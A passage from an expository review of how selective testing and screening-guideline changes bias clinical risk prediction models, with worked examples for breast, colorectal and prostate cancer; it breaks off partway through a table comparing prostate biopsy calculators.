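When the researchers fitted the model without the prevalence constraint, estimated risk first rose with age and then fell, contradicting decades of evidence that breast cancer becomes more common with age over this range. This happened because Britain invites women for a mammogram every three years from 50 to 70. A woman who has one earlier usually has a particular reason, perhaps a lump or an affected relative, so cancer is fairly common among the few younger women who get tested. But many of the women aged 40 to 45 at the start of the study turned 50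 within the ten years and received a routine invitation. Their tested group therefore included many women at ordinary risk, which lowered the share with cancer. Because the model generalised from tested women to everyone, its risk estimates fell after 40.

Fixing the prevalence at 2% corrected this. The model could no longer apply the high cancer rate of tested young women to the many untested ones, because the overall prevalence would have exceeded 2%. It instead assigned untested young women a low risk, and the estimated risk then rose with age. The fitted δ weights also showed that women aged 40 to 45 were more likely to be tested than their risk alone would explain, which matches the invitation policy.

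Among tested women whose data the researchers had not used to fit the model, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth, a ratio of 3.3. Untested women were harder to check. Among those who came back for a later visit, 4.1% of the highest fifth and 1.6% of the lowest had received a diagnosis by then, a ratio of 2.5. The AUC was a modest 0.63 in both groups, though two established breast cancer models, Tyrer-Cuzick and Gail, reached 0.62 and 0.59 with similar information. The estimates of z were also related to family history, although the model had no data on it. In the top fifth, 15.6% of women had a mother or sister with breast cancer, compared with 7.5% in the bottom fifth.

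The check on untested women covers only those who came back to the research clinic, who may be healthier or more worried than those who did not. The ten-year period also came before each woman's first visit to UK Biobank, so the data exclude anyone who had died of breast cancer by then. The assumed prevalence of cancer among untested women needs to be only roughly right. The researchers obtained similar weights when they raised or lowered it by half, but they warn that a wildly wrong figure could distort the model.

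For a screening guideline, the source of that figure is arguably the bigger problem, because national incidence statistics count only recorded diagnoses. A developer who had used the 2019 registry rate for Americans aged 45 to 49 would have left out the symptomless tumours that screening later found, and the constraint would have built that omission into the model.

### Counting untested people as healthy

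A much simpler approach is to label every untested person "no", which developers who use routine records do by default. On the breast cancer data, this produced a plausible age curve but somewhat worse predictions, with an AUC of 0.60 instead of 0.63 among both tested and untested women. The ratio between the highest and lowest fifths fell from 3.3 to 2.4 among tested women and stayed at 2.5 among untested women. As Balachandar and colleagues point out, this approach amounts to a prevalence constraint that implausibly assumes no untested woman has cancer.

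The effect of testing only some people is easier to measure for diseases that show up in a blood sample. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) used data from UK Biobank, which took blood from every participant on joining, whether or not a doctor saw a need for it. Among 186,449 people, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. The share without a record was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anaemia. One abnormal value is not a diagnosis, and doctors may have decided that some borderline results did not need one.

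Records were also missing in a predictable pattern. When the researchers sorted people with diabetic-range blood sugar by their predicted chance of having a record, the share who had one rose from 20% in the lowest tenth to 98% in the highest. They then trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, and used each to choose which 10% of people without a diagnosis to test. The models trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal values than those trained on blood results. For anaemia, choosing the model that best predicted later diagnoses would have meant choosing the worst of those compared at finding people who had low haemoglobin at the start. The equivalent loss for colorectal cancer has not been measured, because researchers cannot give everyone in a cohort of this size a colonoscopy.

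If doctors test some groups less than others, the shortcut also affects those groups unequally. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) introduced the term disparate censorship for a difference in testing rates between groups, and uses undertesting for a difference that remains among people at equal risk. In records from a Boston hospital, Black patients were less likely than White patients to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This establishes disparate censorship, but establishing undertesting would require evidence that the patients were at equal risk. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which a model gives an undertested group low scores, doctors order fewer tests for that group, and the next training set contains even fewer of its cases.

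Undertesting harmed the ranking of patients in only some of the simulations. It had no effect on ranking when the two groups had the same features and the same risks. When the higher-risk group was undertested, the model ranked that group's patients worse as undertesting increased. Undertesting the lower-risk group left the gap in AUC between the groups at or below 0.01, even when nearly all of that group's cases went unrecorded.

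An age-based guideline creates disparate censorship between age groups, and people in their late forties are at lower risk than people in their sixties. The simulations therefore give some reason to hope that an older model still ranks people in their late forties fairly well by risk, even if it underestimates that risk. However, Chang and colleagues assumed that doctors test the highest-risk people in each group first, whereas screening programmes invite people by age.

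### Training only on tested people

The opposite shortcut is to discard everyone without a test result. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) explains when this works. Counting untested people as negative mislabels those who have the disease, but the labels of tested people are correct. Training on tested people alone gives the right risks for everyone if the decision to test depends only on information the developer also has, because tested and untested people with the same features then have the same chance of disease. The British mammography data violate this condition. As a result, when Balachandar and her colleagues trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting models on tested women alone, all of them implausibly predicted that risk falls at older ages.

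A common correction is to weight each tested person by 1 divided by their estimated chance of being tested, so that a tested person from a rarely tested group represents many untested ones. The weights become unstable when that chance is close to zero. If one in 1,000 people with a certain record is tested, that person counts 1,000 times and can distort the model if they are unusual. Weighting also cannot account for reasons for testing that are missing from the data, and it did not remove the false age curve in the breast cancer study.

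Chang and Wiens propose a different method, which fills in a probable label for each untested person, refits the model so that predicted risk multiplied by the chance of a test agrees with the recorded labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. It reduced bias more than simpler methods did in simulations and on a partly simulated sepsis task. But the model learns nothing about people who have no chance of a test, and before 2018 many symptom-free Americans in their forties had almost no chance of one.

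Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) showed in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that training a model only on tested people can reverse its risk ranking. They studied models that try to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the syndrome show clearly on an ECG, but others may leave it normal. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, an invasive test, and they decide whom to test partly from symptoms and blood results that are not given to the model.

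Bayes' rule shows how the reversal happens. Suppose 5% of patients have a form of the disease that is invisible on the ECG, whether their ECG is normal or abnormal. If the ECG is abnormal, doctors test 90% of patients regardless of other symptoms, so the invisible form is present in 5% of tested patients and 5% of untested ones. If the ECG is normal, doctors test 90% of patients who have the invisible form, because of their other symptoms, but only 10% of those who do not. Among tested patients with a normal ECG, the odds of invisible disease are (5/95) × (90/10), which is a probability of 32%. Among untested patients with a normal ECG, the probability is 0.6%. A model trained on tested patients may therefore learn to associate a normal ECG with higher risk, and it will apply the same association to untested patients, for whom a normal ECG indicates lower risk.

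The researchers found this pattern in data from an American emergency department. They trained three ECG models on patients who had catheterisation, to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among such patients. The researchers then applied them to 65,854 visits without catheterisation or a stress test, and checked the scores against deaths and other major cardiac events within 30 days. The AUCs were 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 of random guessing, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. These events are an imperfect measure of missed disease because they can have other causes.

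The choice of label made a large difference. Models trained on Chinese data to recognise types of heart attack reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 among the same untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31. In simulations, weighting by each patient's true chance of being tested prevented the reversal, but this required information the model lacked, and weighting by the ECG alone did not prevent it.

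Schubert and colleagues suggest that breast cancer models could go wrong in the same way, because some invasive cancers do not show on a mammogram and doctors find them by other means. Colorectal cancer models seem vulnerable too. If a developer trained a model only on people under 50 who had a colonoscopy, many of them would have had it because of a relative's cancer or a symptom that nobody entered in the record. The model could then overestimate the risk for people with unremarkable records.

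### Modelling the testing process over time

Another approach is to model hidden disease and testing as separate processes that unfold over time. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a patient moves from no disease to early and then late disease, and that the chance of a test in each period depends on the stage and the patient's group. Late-stage diagnoses then give information about how long the disease went unnoticed. In British records, patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test for kidney disease in any six months. The researchers estimated how often patients without diabetes would have been diagnosed with kidney disease if doctors had tested them at the same rate as patients with diabetes. Measured against that target, the ratio of observed to expected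 cases improved from 1.55 to 1.01.

This method nearly separates P(disease | x) from the bracketed term, and stage at diagnosis is available for cancer too. But it assumes that each group's testing rate stays constant over time, so a developer who applied it to colorectal records from before and after 2021 would have to let u vary by year as well as by age.

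## Why the older model misses the newly detected cases

In a hypothetical cohort of 100,000 people aged 45 to 49, 100 have colorectal cancer. In a year without screening, 30 of the 100 are diagnosed because of symptoms. The other 70 feel well, so their cancers are not recorded. A model built on earlier data correctly predicts 30 diagnoses. It flags 1,000 people, including 20 of the 30 who are diagnosed, so its sensitivity is 67%.

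Now suppose the starting age has already fallen to 45 and 30% of the cohort go for screening, with a test that finds 90% of tumours. Screening finds 70 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 19 of the 70 hidden cancers, so the records contain 49 cases instead of 30. The model still predicts 30 cases and flags the same 1,000 people, because its inputs have not changed. The 19 extra patients had no symptoms, so assume none of them is among the 1,000. Sensitivity falls to 20 of 49, or 41%, and O/E rises from 1.0 to 49/30, or 1.6.

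AUC falls too. For a mixture of two kinds of case, it equals the average of their separate AUCs, weighted by the number of cases. If it is 0.85 for symptom-detected cases and 0.60 for screen-detected ones, the mixture gives:

(30 × 0.85 + 19 × 0.60) / 49 ≈ 0.75

On average, the 19 patients score higher than 60% of people without a diagnosis. That is slightly better than chance, but far below the top 1% that the model flags.

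### The model missed these cancers before, too

Without screening, the records listed all 70 people with hidden tumours as healthy, so the model's low scores for them looked correct. The model flags 20 of the 100 cancers in both versions of the year. The table shows the same example with higher screening uptake and everything else unchanged.

| Share screened | Recorded cases | Measured sensitivity | O/E | AUC | Share of all 100 cancers flagged |
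|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 67% | 1.0 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 30% | 49 | 41% | 1.6 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 60% | 68 | 29% | 2.3 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 100% | 93 | 22% | 3.1 | 0.68 | 20% |

As screening uptake rises, measured sensitivity approaches the true figure of 20%. The original 67% was accurate only for cancers that caused symptoms within the year, so it overstated the model's chance of detecting a cancer even before the guideline changed.

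The assumption that the model flags none of the 19 is extreme. Real models may flag some, and how many depends on what they use to predict cancer.

### A low starting risk for people in their forties

Most record-based models for colorectal cancer depend heavily on age. ColonFlag, one of the best studied, is a commercial algorithm that uses age, sex and a blood count to compute a score from 0 to 100. Putri, Sujana and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies of it in *Efficacy of ColonFlag as a Complete Blood Count-Based Machine Learning Algorithm*. In one American study, age alone had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the full algorithm. Two British studies tested how well it predicted diagnoses 18 to 24 months ahead. When the researchers compared cases only with non-cases of the same age, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.58 in one study and from 0.74 to 0.54 in the other.

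A newer pair of models, BLOODTRACC, has the same weakness. The models, one for men and one for women, use age and five-year trends in three blood-count measures to predict a diagnosis two years later. *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)* (Virdee, Birks and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the models on the records of 6.5 million English patients. The AUC was 0.73 for men and 0.74 for women overall, but between 0.54 and 0.63 within age groups.

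A 47-year-old therefore starts with a low score, and a normal blood count does little to raise it. The low score is mostly justified, because colorectal cancer is less common at 47 than at 67, but it is also partly due to the lack of screening at 47 during the years the training data cover.

Developers can reduce the influence of age by matching on it. *Predicting Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer in Individuals Below Screening Age Using Machine Learning*, the Florida study of people under 45, matched each case with five people of similar age who had no such diagnosis, so its models had to rely on other features. But matching also made one person in six a case, so the predicted probabilities would need rescaling to represent real risks. The researchers focused on measures such as AUC and did not assess calibration.

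### Signs that appear with symptoms

A slowly bleeding tumour can cause anaemia, which a blood count may reveal before the patient notices anything. *Genetics, primary care records and lifestyle factors for short-term dynamic risk prediction* (Ip, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from the records of 160,507 UK Biobank participants to predict a diagnosis within two years. After age, the strongest predictors were iron-deficiency anaemia, which multiplied the rate of diagnosis by 3.9, and rectal bleeding, which multiplied it by 2.7. *Clinical Prediction Models Incorporating Blood Test Trend for Cancer Detection* (Virdee, 2025) similarly reports that, for ColonFlag, adding the trend in haemoglobin to age and sex raised the AUC by about 0.11, more than any other blood measure.

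The Florida models used the same kinds of signs. Bleeding in the digestive tract and other bowel disorders raised the predicted risk, and anaemia became a leading predictor once the researchers removed all cancer-related features. Of the people with colon cancer, 38% had a recorded diagnosis of "other anemias", compared with 21% of the people matched to them.

Many people whose cancer is found through screening have none of these signs. Blood changes are often subtle even among colorectal cancer patients in general, as Kinar, Akiva and colleagues (2017) note in *Performance analysis of a machine learning flagging system*.

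The signs also tend to appear close to diagnosis. When the Florida study used only information from at least five years before diagnosis, instead of everything up to diagnosis, the best AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.69 for colon cancer and from 0.83 to 0.72 for rectal cancer. Most of the drop had already occurred with a three-year cutoff. ColonFlag's AUC in a British validation was 0.84 at three to six months before diagnosis and 0.75 at two to three years. BLOODTRACC's AUC rose to 0.84 for men and 0.91 for women when Virdee and colleagues included blood tests from the last two years before diagnosis, although they warn that patients have more frequent tests as diagnosis approaches, which introduces bias.

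Screening finds many tumours years before they would have caused symptoms, so the results at three and five years give a rough idea of how these models would rank screen-detected cases. If the invented model's AUC for those cases were 0.69 instead of 0.60, its overall AUC would fall to 0.79 rather than 0.75.

### ColonFlag in people without symptoms

A screening centre in Calgary, Canada, provides a more direct test. In *Prediction of findings at screening colonoscopy using a machine learning algorithm*, Hilsden, Heitman and colleagues (2018) calculated ColonFlag scores for 17,676 people aged 50 to 75 who had a screening colonoscopy there. The centre sent anyone with bowel symptoms or new anaemia elsewhere, so the people studied were older than the 19 extra patients but otherwise much like them. Colonoscopy found cancer in 60 of the 17,676.

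When set to flag the top 10% of scores, ColonFlag flagged about 28% of the cancers. Hilsden and colleagues cite 56% at a comparable threshold in an earlier Israeli validation, which was not limited to screening. The comparison is only approximate, because the populations differed in other ways and 60 cancers is a small sample, but it suggests that sensitivity may be about half as high when a cancer has not yet caused symptoms.

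ColonFlag flagged more of the cancers than the 10% expected by chance. If the invented model also flagged screen-detected cases half as often as symptom-detected ones, it would catch 6 of the 19. Its sensitivity would then fall from 67% to 53%, a smaller drop than in the original example but still large.

The tumour's location also matters. In one study that Putri and colleagues reviewed, a very high ColonFlag score was associated with 93 times the odds of cancer in the caecum, at the start of the large bowel, but only 10 times the odds of rectal cancer. A likely explanation from the Florida researchers is that tumours higher in the bowel can bleed unnoticed for long enough to cause anaemia, whereas bleeding from the rectum is usually visible. This puts blood-count models at a disadvantage in people aged 45 to 49, among whom local-stage rectal cancer was the fastest-growing group in the registry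 data after 2019.

Early-stage cancer is not necessarily harder to predict. BLOODTRACC ranked early-stage cases slightly better than late-stage ones, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.72 for women. Its AUC also tended to be higher in younger age groups, so its developers think it may help with early-onset cancer. However, early-stage tumours can cause symptoms, so the English records do not establish that the model works in people without symptoms.

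Medical records may contain more information about symptomless cancers than older models use. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes a model that uses blood tests, diagnoses and medications and was trained on 87,825 screening colonoscopies. Its AUC for cancer was 0.93 in a separate set of 21,957 colonoscopies. If other hospitals reproduce this result, it would suggest that older models give screen-detected cases low scores partly because of the cases in their training data, not only because the records lack warning signs.

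### Past tests and visits

Doctors order tests when they suspect something is wrong, so the fact that a test was done can predict cancer whatever its result. Among UK Biobank participants with bowel symptoms, Ip and colleagues found that those with a recent blood test for inflammation on record were diagnosed with cancer at 2.9 times the rate of those without one, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.8).

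CT scans contributed considerably to the Florida models, but the records did not give the reason for the scans. Some patients may have been scanned for symptoms of an undiagnosed cancer. Others may have been scanned for an unrelated reason and had the tumour found by chance. The researchers also suggest that a scan may indicate good access to care, which makes an eventual diagnosis more likely.

Records of earlier scans and blood tests are useful predictors as long as suspicion leads to the diagnosis. A healthy 46-year-old who returns a mailed stool kit may have no such records, which will lower the model's estimate of their risk. Some people will not receive a score. Hilsden and colleagues had to exclude 10,009 of 27,685 potentially eligible people (36%) because they had no blood count from the past year. Younger people without symptoms may be even less likely to have a recent blood count.

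The single-centre model for ages 35 to 50 has a more unusual problem because one of its features is the reason the patient had a colonoscopy. *Utility of machine learning in developing a predictive model* (Hussan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 3,116 people who had their first colonoscopy at Ohio State University between 2017 and 2020, about half for screening and half because of symptoms. Since everyone in the study had the test, few of the people labelled healthy can have had an undetected cancer. But bleeding as the reason for the colonoscopy was a leading predictor of cancer, and someone who has not been referred for one has no reason recorded. The model would need a substitute for this feature before a clinic could use it to decide whom to refer.

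The study is also too small to show how well the model works. It included 16 cancers, and the reported sensitivities of 50% and 75% imply that only four were in the test set. The neural network's AUC was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.00, so the data are compatible with both random guessing and perfect ranking. The negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that 99% of people with a low score had no cancer, offers little reassurance because 99.5% of all participants had no cancer.

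With high-risk polyps included, there were 478 cases and the best AUC was 0.64, a better-supported estimate. Hussan and colleagues also compared people aged 46 to 49 who came for screening with those who came because of symptoms. Apart from the symptoms themselves, only tobacco use and triglyceride levels differed significantly. This gives some reason to think the remaining features would work similarly in both groups.

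### A threshold chosen for the old cases

Even a model that ranks screen-detected cases reasonably well will miss them if its threshold is too high. In the invented cohort, the 1,000 flagged people include 20 recorded cases, a risk of 2%. Among the other 99,000, 70 have a hidden cancer, a risk of about 0.07%. A better-calibrated model could estimate two or three times the risk for these people, and they would still be far below the threshold.

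To bring sensitivity back to 67% by lowering the threshold, the clinic would have to flag 33 of the 49 recorded cases, 13 more than before. Because the unflagged cases rank only slightly above average, it would probably have to flag about a third of the cohort, or more than 30,000 people instead of 1,000.

Thresholds used in practice also depend on the group they were chosen for. English guidelines recommend urgent referral for suspected cancer when the risk exceeds 3%, and Virdee says this figure often guides the referral of patients with symptoms. There is no clear cut-off for more general populations. In BLOODTRACC, the top 1% of predicted risks began at 0.78% for men and 0.69% for women, so a 3% threshold would flag hardly anyone. Even flagging the top 1% caught only 3.6% of the men and 5.0% of the women who were later diagnosed.

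### No direct test of the 2018 to 2021 change

No published study seems to have tested the same colorectal model on people aged 45 to 49 before and after the starting age changed. The Florida researchers came closest in method. They trained a model on data from before 2015, tested it on later data and found that the AUC fell by about 0.02. But the 2015 cutoff was three years before the ACS changed its guideline, and everyone in the study was under 45. The small decline could have many causes.

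There is even less evidence about the change for the blood-test models. Virdee reviewed 16 studies, and none had recruited anyone after 2020. Only the Calgary study was limited to people without symptoms. Four studies of ColonFlag gave a combined AUC of 0.81 for diagnoses within six months, but only one external validation of any of the models checked calibration. It found that ColonFlag was poorly calibrated in British records. Because researchers rarely check calibration, they would probably miss a rise in O/E like the one in the invented cohort.

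A direct test would apply a model trained on pre-2018 records to people aged 45 to 49 in 2017 and again in 2022, and report screen-detected and symptom-detected cases separately. Until someone does this, the Calgary results are probably the best guide to the size of the effect, despite the difference in age.

### When a miss does harm

Doctors did find the cancers of the 19 people whom the invented model newly "misses". These people went for screening because of their age, despite their low scores. The fall in sensitivity from 67% to 41% does not harm people aged 45 to 49 as long as all of them are offered screening regardless of their score. A model that helps doctors decide how urgently to investigate a 47-year-old with bleeding is also largely unaffected, because patients with symptoms still get the same scores they would have before.

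The risk is greater if the score decides who gets tested. Hussan and colleagues suggest combining a risk model with a stool test for people under 50, partly to reduce the number of colonoscopies. If a clinic tested only the 1,000 flagged people in the invented cohort, it would reach 20 people whose symptoms would have led to a diagnosis that year anyway, and perhaps one or two of the 70 with hidden cancers. Offering screening to everyone found 19 of the 70, even though only 30% accepted.

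That comparison is somewhat unfair because the open offer used 30,000 tests and the model only 1,000. If the clinic offered tests to the 30,000 people with the highest scores and all of them accepted, it would find about 27 of the 70 hidden cancers, assuming scores follow bell curves of equal width. Even an AUC of 0.60 is better than choosing people at random. The danger comes mainly from combining a weak score with a high threshold and treating everyone below it as safe. Leaving those people untested could also set off the feedback loop that Chang and colleagues describe.

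Hilsden and colleagues propose a safer use, in which the clinic sends reminders to unscreened people with high scores. A low score would do no harm unless the clinic stopped inviting people with low scores to be screened, or those people took not getting a reminder as good news.

*Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer* points out that a substantial proportion of early-onset cases still occur before 45, when people at average risk are not routinely screened. The Florida researchers hope their models can identify people aged 18 to 44 who would benefit from a test. For someone of that age with no symptoms or family history, the model's score might be the only reason a doctor would offer a test, so missing a case could delay the diagnosis by years.

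## Other kinds of guideline change: prostate, lung and breast cancer

Cancer records include more cases when guidelines lower the starting age for screening and fewer when they advise against it. The USPSTF advised against the screening test for prostate cancer in 2012 and partly withdrew that advice in 2018, and the ACS recommended regular testing in November 2026. Over the same period, the USPSTF extended lung screening to lighter smokers and breast screening to all women in their forties.

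The prostate test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the gland releases into the blood. Because both cancer and harmless enlargement of the prostate can raise the level, a man with a high result may have a biopsy. A doctor takes several thin cores of tissue with a needle, and a pathologist gives any cancer a Gleason score. A score of 6 usually means a slow-growing tumour that may never do harm, and scores of 8 to 10 mean an aggressive one. Researchers generally call a cancer "clinically significant" if it scores 7 or higher.

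Many older men have small prostate tumours without knowing it, so the number of recorded cases depends heavily on how many men have a PSA test. PSA screening began in the 1980s, and US incidence peaked at 237 per 100,000 men in 1992, according to *Recent decline in prostate cancer incidence in the United States*.

### Advice against the PSA test, and its return

The USPSTF advised against testing men aged 75 and over in 2008. *Prostate Cancer Screening Trends After United States Preventative Services Task Force Guidelines* (Patel, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) summarises two large trials that reported results in 2009. An American trial of more than 75,000 men found no difference in prostate cancer deaths between men assigned to annual PSA tests and a comparison group, but the men in the comparison group seem to have had at least as much PSA testing as the others. A European trial of more than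 160,000 men found 20% fewer prostate cancer deaths with screening after about nine years, but doctors had to screen over 1,400 men to prevent one death. The USPSTF decided that the harms of screening outweighed the benefits. Its draft recommendation in October 2011 advised against PSA screening at any age, and it finalised this advice with a grade D in May 2012.

The USPSTF began a partial reversal five years later. Healio's *USPSTF changes recommendation on prostate cancer screening* (2017) reports that the panel's new draft proposed a grade C for ages 55 to 69 because it now considered the benefits and harms closely balanced. The USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2018) let men of those ages decide individually after talking with a clinician. The USPSTF's *Screening for Prostate Cancer* says doctors should not screen men who express no preference for the test, and the grade D remained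 for men 70 and over. A grade C doesn't oblige insurers to pay, so the 2018 change was much weaker than the grade B recommendation for colorectal screening at 45.

The ACS guideline of 12 November 2026 goes considerably further. In its previous guideline, from 2010, the society advised most men to discuss the test with a doctor but did not directly recommend regular screening. The American Cancer Society (2026) now recommends a PSA-based test every two years for men at average risk from 50 to 69. It recommends a yearly test from 45 to 69 for Black men and for other men with a strong family history, meaning a father, brother or son diagnosed before 65, or several such relatives diagnosed at any age. For men with a single close relative diagnosed at 65 or later, it recommends a test every two years, starting at 45. From 70 to 74, the decision is individual. The society cites stronger evidence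 that screening prevents deaths, and better ways to handle a high result, such as further tests before a biopsy and monitoring instead of immediate treatment.

American doctors therefore have two different sets of advice. The ACS recommends regular tests for a 52-year-old man at average risk, but the USPSTF's recommendation doesn't begin until age 55. The USPSTF lists an update as in progress, though according to AcademyHealth, prostate screening was not among the draft recommendations the panel took up in November 2026.

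### The men who reached biopsy after 2012

PSA testing began to fall before the guideline changed. Patel and colleagues counted 16,333 screening tests at a public hospital in New York from 2008 to 2014, and the annual number dropped from 3,307 to 1,234. The decline began in 2010, and the largest fall, 29%, came in 2012. Cholesterol tests, used as a control, stayed roughly stable, so the hospital had not simply lost patients. Prostate biopsies fell by 73%.

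Which men still had a biopsy matters as much for a model. *Changes in the outcome of prostate biopsies after preventive task force recommendation* (Zakaria, Dragomir and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the charts of all 4,362 men who had a biopsy at a Montreal hospital from 2010 to 2016. Canada's task force advised against PSA screening only in October 2014, but the researchers used the American draft of October 2011 as their main dividing line. After that draft, the number of biopsies fell by an average of 10.6% a year, while the share that found cancer did not change significantly.

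The researchers compared PSA and grade among 1,425 of the men with cancer, 448 diagnosed before the draft and 977 after it. Median PSA rose from 6.4 to 8.0 nanograms per millilitre, and the share with a Gleason score of 8 to 10 rose from 18.1% to 31.2%. Taken alone, these percentages could suggest that aggressive cancer became much more common. The yearly counts give a different picture:

| Gleason score | Cancers in 2010 | Cancers in 2016 |
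|---|---|---|
| 6 | 145 | 47 |
| 7 | 77 | 59 |
| 8 to 10 | 49 | 50 |
| All | 271 | 156 |

The hospital diagnosed almost the same number of high-grade cancers in 2010 and 2016, although the number reached 66 in both 2012 and 2013. The high-grade share rose mainly because the number of low-grade cases fell by two thirds. The number of cancers with a score of 7 fell too, so the drop can't be explained by pathologists now giving a 7 to some tumours they would once have scored 6.

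A smaller study from Brooklyn suggests the same, but less clearly. *Changes observed in prostate biopsy practices in an inner city hospital* (Tam, Khusid and colleagues, 2018) compared 202 men who had a first biopsy before May 2012 with 208 who had one afterwards. More than 90% of them were Black. The two periods were about equally long, so the rate of biopsies hardly changed. Median PSA rose from 7.1 to 7.8. Among men with cancer, the median share of cores that contained it rose from 29.5% to 58%. The share with intermediate or high-risk disease rose from 58.8% to 70.1%, but with only about 100 cancers in each period, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

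Other hospitals reported similar changes. Zakaria and colleagues cite a Toronto hospital network where the median number of biopsies per month fell from 58 to 35.5. Patel and colleagues note that the number of intermediate and high-grade cancers found there, which screening is meant to catch, also fell, at least for a time, from 17.5 to 10 a month. Another American study compared the 30 months before and after the recommendation and found that biopsies fell by 31% and the share of high-risk cancers rose from 34% to 46%.

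National figures show the effect on recorded diagnoses. *Prostate Cancer Statistics* (2026) reports that US incidence fell by almost 40% from 2007 to 2014, mainly because fewer localised cancers were diagnosed. According to *Temporal Trends in Six Major Cancers*, incidence then rose by 1.7% a year until 2023. The American Cancer Society's *Prostate Cancer Awareness Month* (2026) puts the increase at 3% a year from 2014 to 2022, with the steepest rise in advanced disease. Less screening is a plausible reason for the rise in advanced disease, because some cancers would have gone unnoticed until they had spread.

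Canadian data fit this explanation. From 2010 to 2017, stage IV prostate cancer increased by 3.7% a year among men aged 50 to 74, according to *Canadian Prostate Cancer Trends in the Context of PSA Screening Guideline Changes*. However, the number of cases with no recorded stage fell over the same years, so part of the increase may reflect more complete records.

The trends began years before the guidelines changed, which makes it hard to split the data at a guideline's date. The American rise began four years before the USPSTF relaxed its advice. In Switzerland, *Prostate Cancer Incidence, Mortality, and Survival in Switzerland* shows incidence falling from 2004, seven years before a national board advised against screening, and rising again after 2014. Doctors read the same trials as the panels and may change their practice before the panels issue new advice.

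### What less screening does to a prediction model

The formula for recorded diagnoses also applies when screening falls. Suppose that over one year symptoms reveal 10% of prostate tumours, half of men go for screening, and a PSA test followed by a biopsy finds 80% of the remaining tumours in those men. The recorded share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.46. If uptake falls to 30%, the share drops to 0.32. An older model that was well calibrated now predicts too many diagnoses, and its ratio of observed to expected cases falls to about 0.69. The assumed 40% relative fall in uptake is close to the 39% drop in PSA testing found in one survey of American doctors' visits.

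Measured sensitivity may improve at the same time. Suppose there are 1,000 tumours, and the model flags 70% of symptom-detected cases and 30% of screen-detected ones. It flags 178 of 460 recorded cases (39%) before the guideline change and 135 of 316 (43%) afterwards. Sensitivity rises because doctors record fewer screen-detected cases, which the model is more likely to miss, even though the model is no better at finding cancer.

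The direction of the error depends on when the developer collected the training data. A model from 2005, when PSA testing was common, probably predicted too many diagnoses in 2014. A model trained on records from 2013 to 2017 is likely to predict too few if screening returns because doctors follow the 2026 ACS guideline, especially in the first years, when they test men who have not had a PSA test for a long time.

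The new guideline would also change what a model learns about race and family history. It recommends a test every year from age 45 for Black men and men with a strong family history, and every two years from age 50 for other men. Some of the additional diagnoses in the first group will come from the additional tests, and a model trained on those records cannot separate this effect from a real difference in risk. Because Black men and men with a strong family history do have a higher risk, the error would be easy to overlook. This is the disparate censorship that Chang and colleagues describe, except that here the guideline prescribes the difference in testing.

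Many prostate models estimate only the chance that a biopsy will find cancer in a man who is already being considered for one. Less screening affects such a calculator only by changing which men are considered. If doctors wait for a higher PSA before they refer anyone, a calculator that uses PSA will assign those men a higher risk and can stay accurate. It will become inaccurate if doctors select men using information it doesn't include, such as a steep rise in PSA over several tests.

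The Montreal data suggest that something like this happened. After adjusting for age, PSA, prostate volume and the number of cores, Zakaria and colleagues found that men diagnosed after October 2011 had twice the odds of a high-grade cancer as men diagnosed earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7). Since the overall share of positive biopsies was stable, an older calculator would probably have underestimated the chance of high-grade cancer in this hospital. So the same guideline could make a population model predict too many cancers and a biopsy calculator predict too few high-grade ones. The evidence is limited because it comes from one hospital, covers only men with cancer, and doesn't include a test of any calculator.

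### Three calculators from three testing regimes

Three widely used prostate biopsy calculators were developed using data from men who were selected for biopsy in very different ways. Each calculator probably reflects, to some extent, how its patients were selected.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT) tested whether a drug could prevent prostate cancer, and its risk calculator is based on data from the men who took a placebo. The trial offered men a biopsy at the end even if their PSA was normal. Its data therefore include many men whom an ordinary clinic would never have biopsied, which makes selective labels less of a problem than in most datasets.

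The Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group (PBCG) instead built its calculator from the clinical records of 5,992 men who visited North American centres for prostate cancer testing and follow-up. Doctors had usually referred these men for a clinical reason. Their median PSA was 6.0, 28% had an abnormal finding when a doctor felt the prostate, and 32% had clinically significant cancer.

The Rotterdam calculator comes from the Dutch part of the European screening trial. Men received regular PSA tests and had a biopsy if the level reached 3 ng/mL or the physical examination was abnormal. Doctors found significant cancer in only 9% of men having their first biopsy and 5% of men who had already had a negative one.

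### Calibration in a Swedish screening cohort

*External Validation of the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group Risk Calculator* (Engel, Palsdottir and colleagues, 2022) compared the PBCG and Rotterdam calculators in a Stockholm study. The study enrolled 58,818 men aged 50 to 69, picked at random from the general population, from 2012 to 2015. The comparison covers the 5,841 men with a PSA of at least 3 who had a biopsy, of whom 1,054 (18%) had significant cancer.

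| | Rotterdam | PBCG |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Screening trial | Clinical records |
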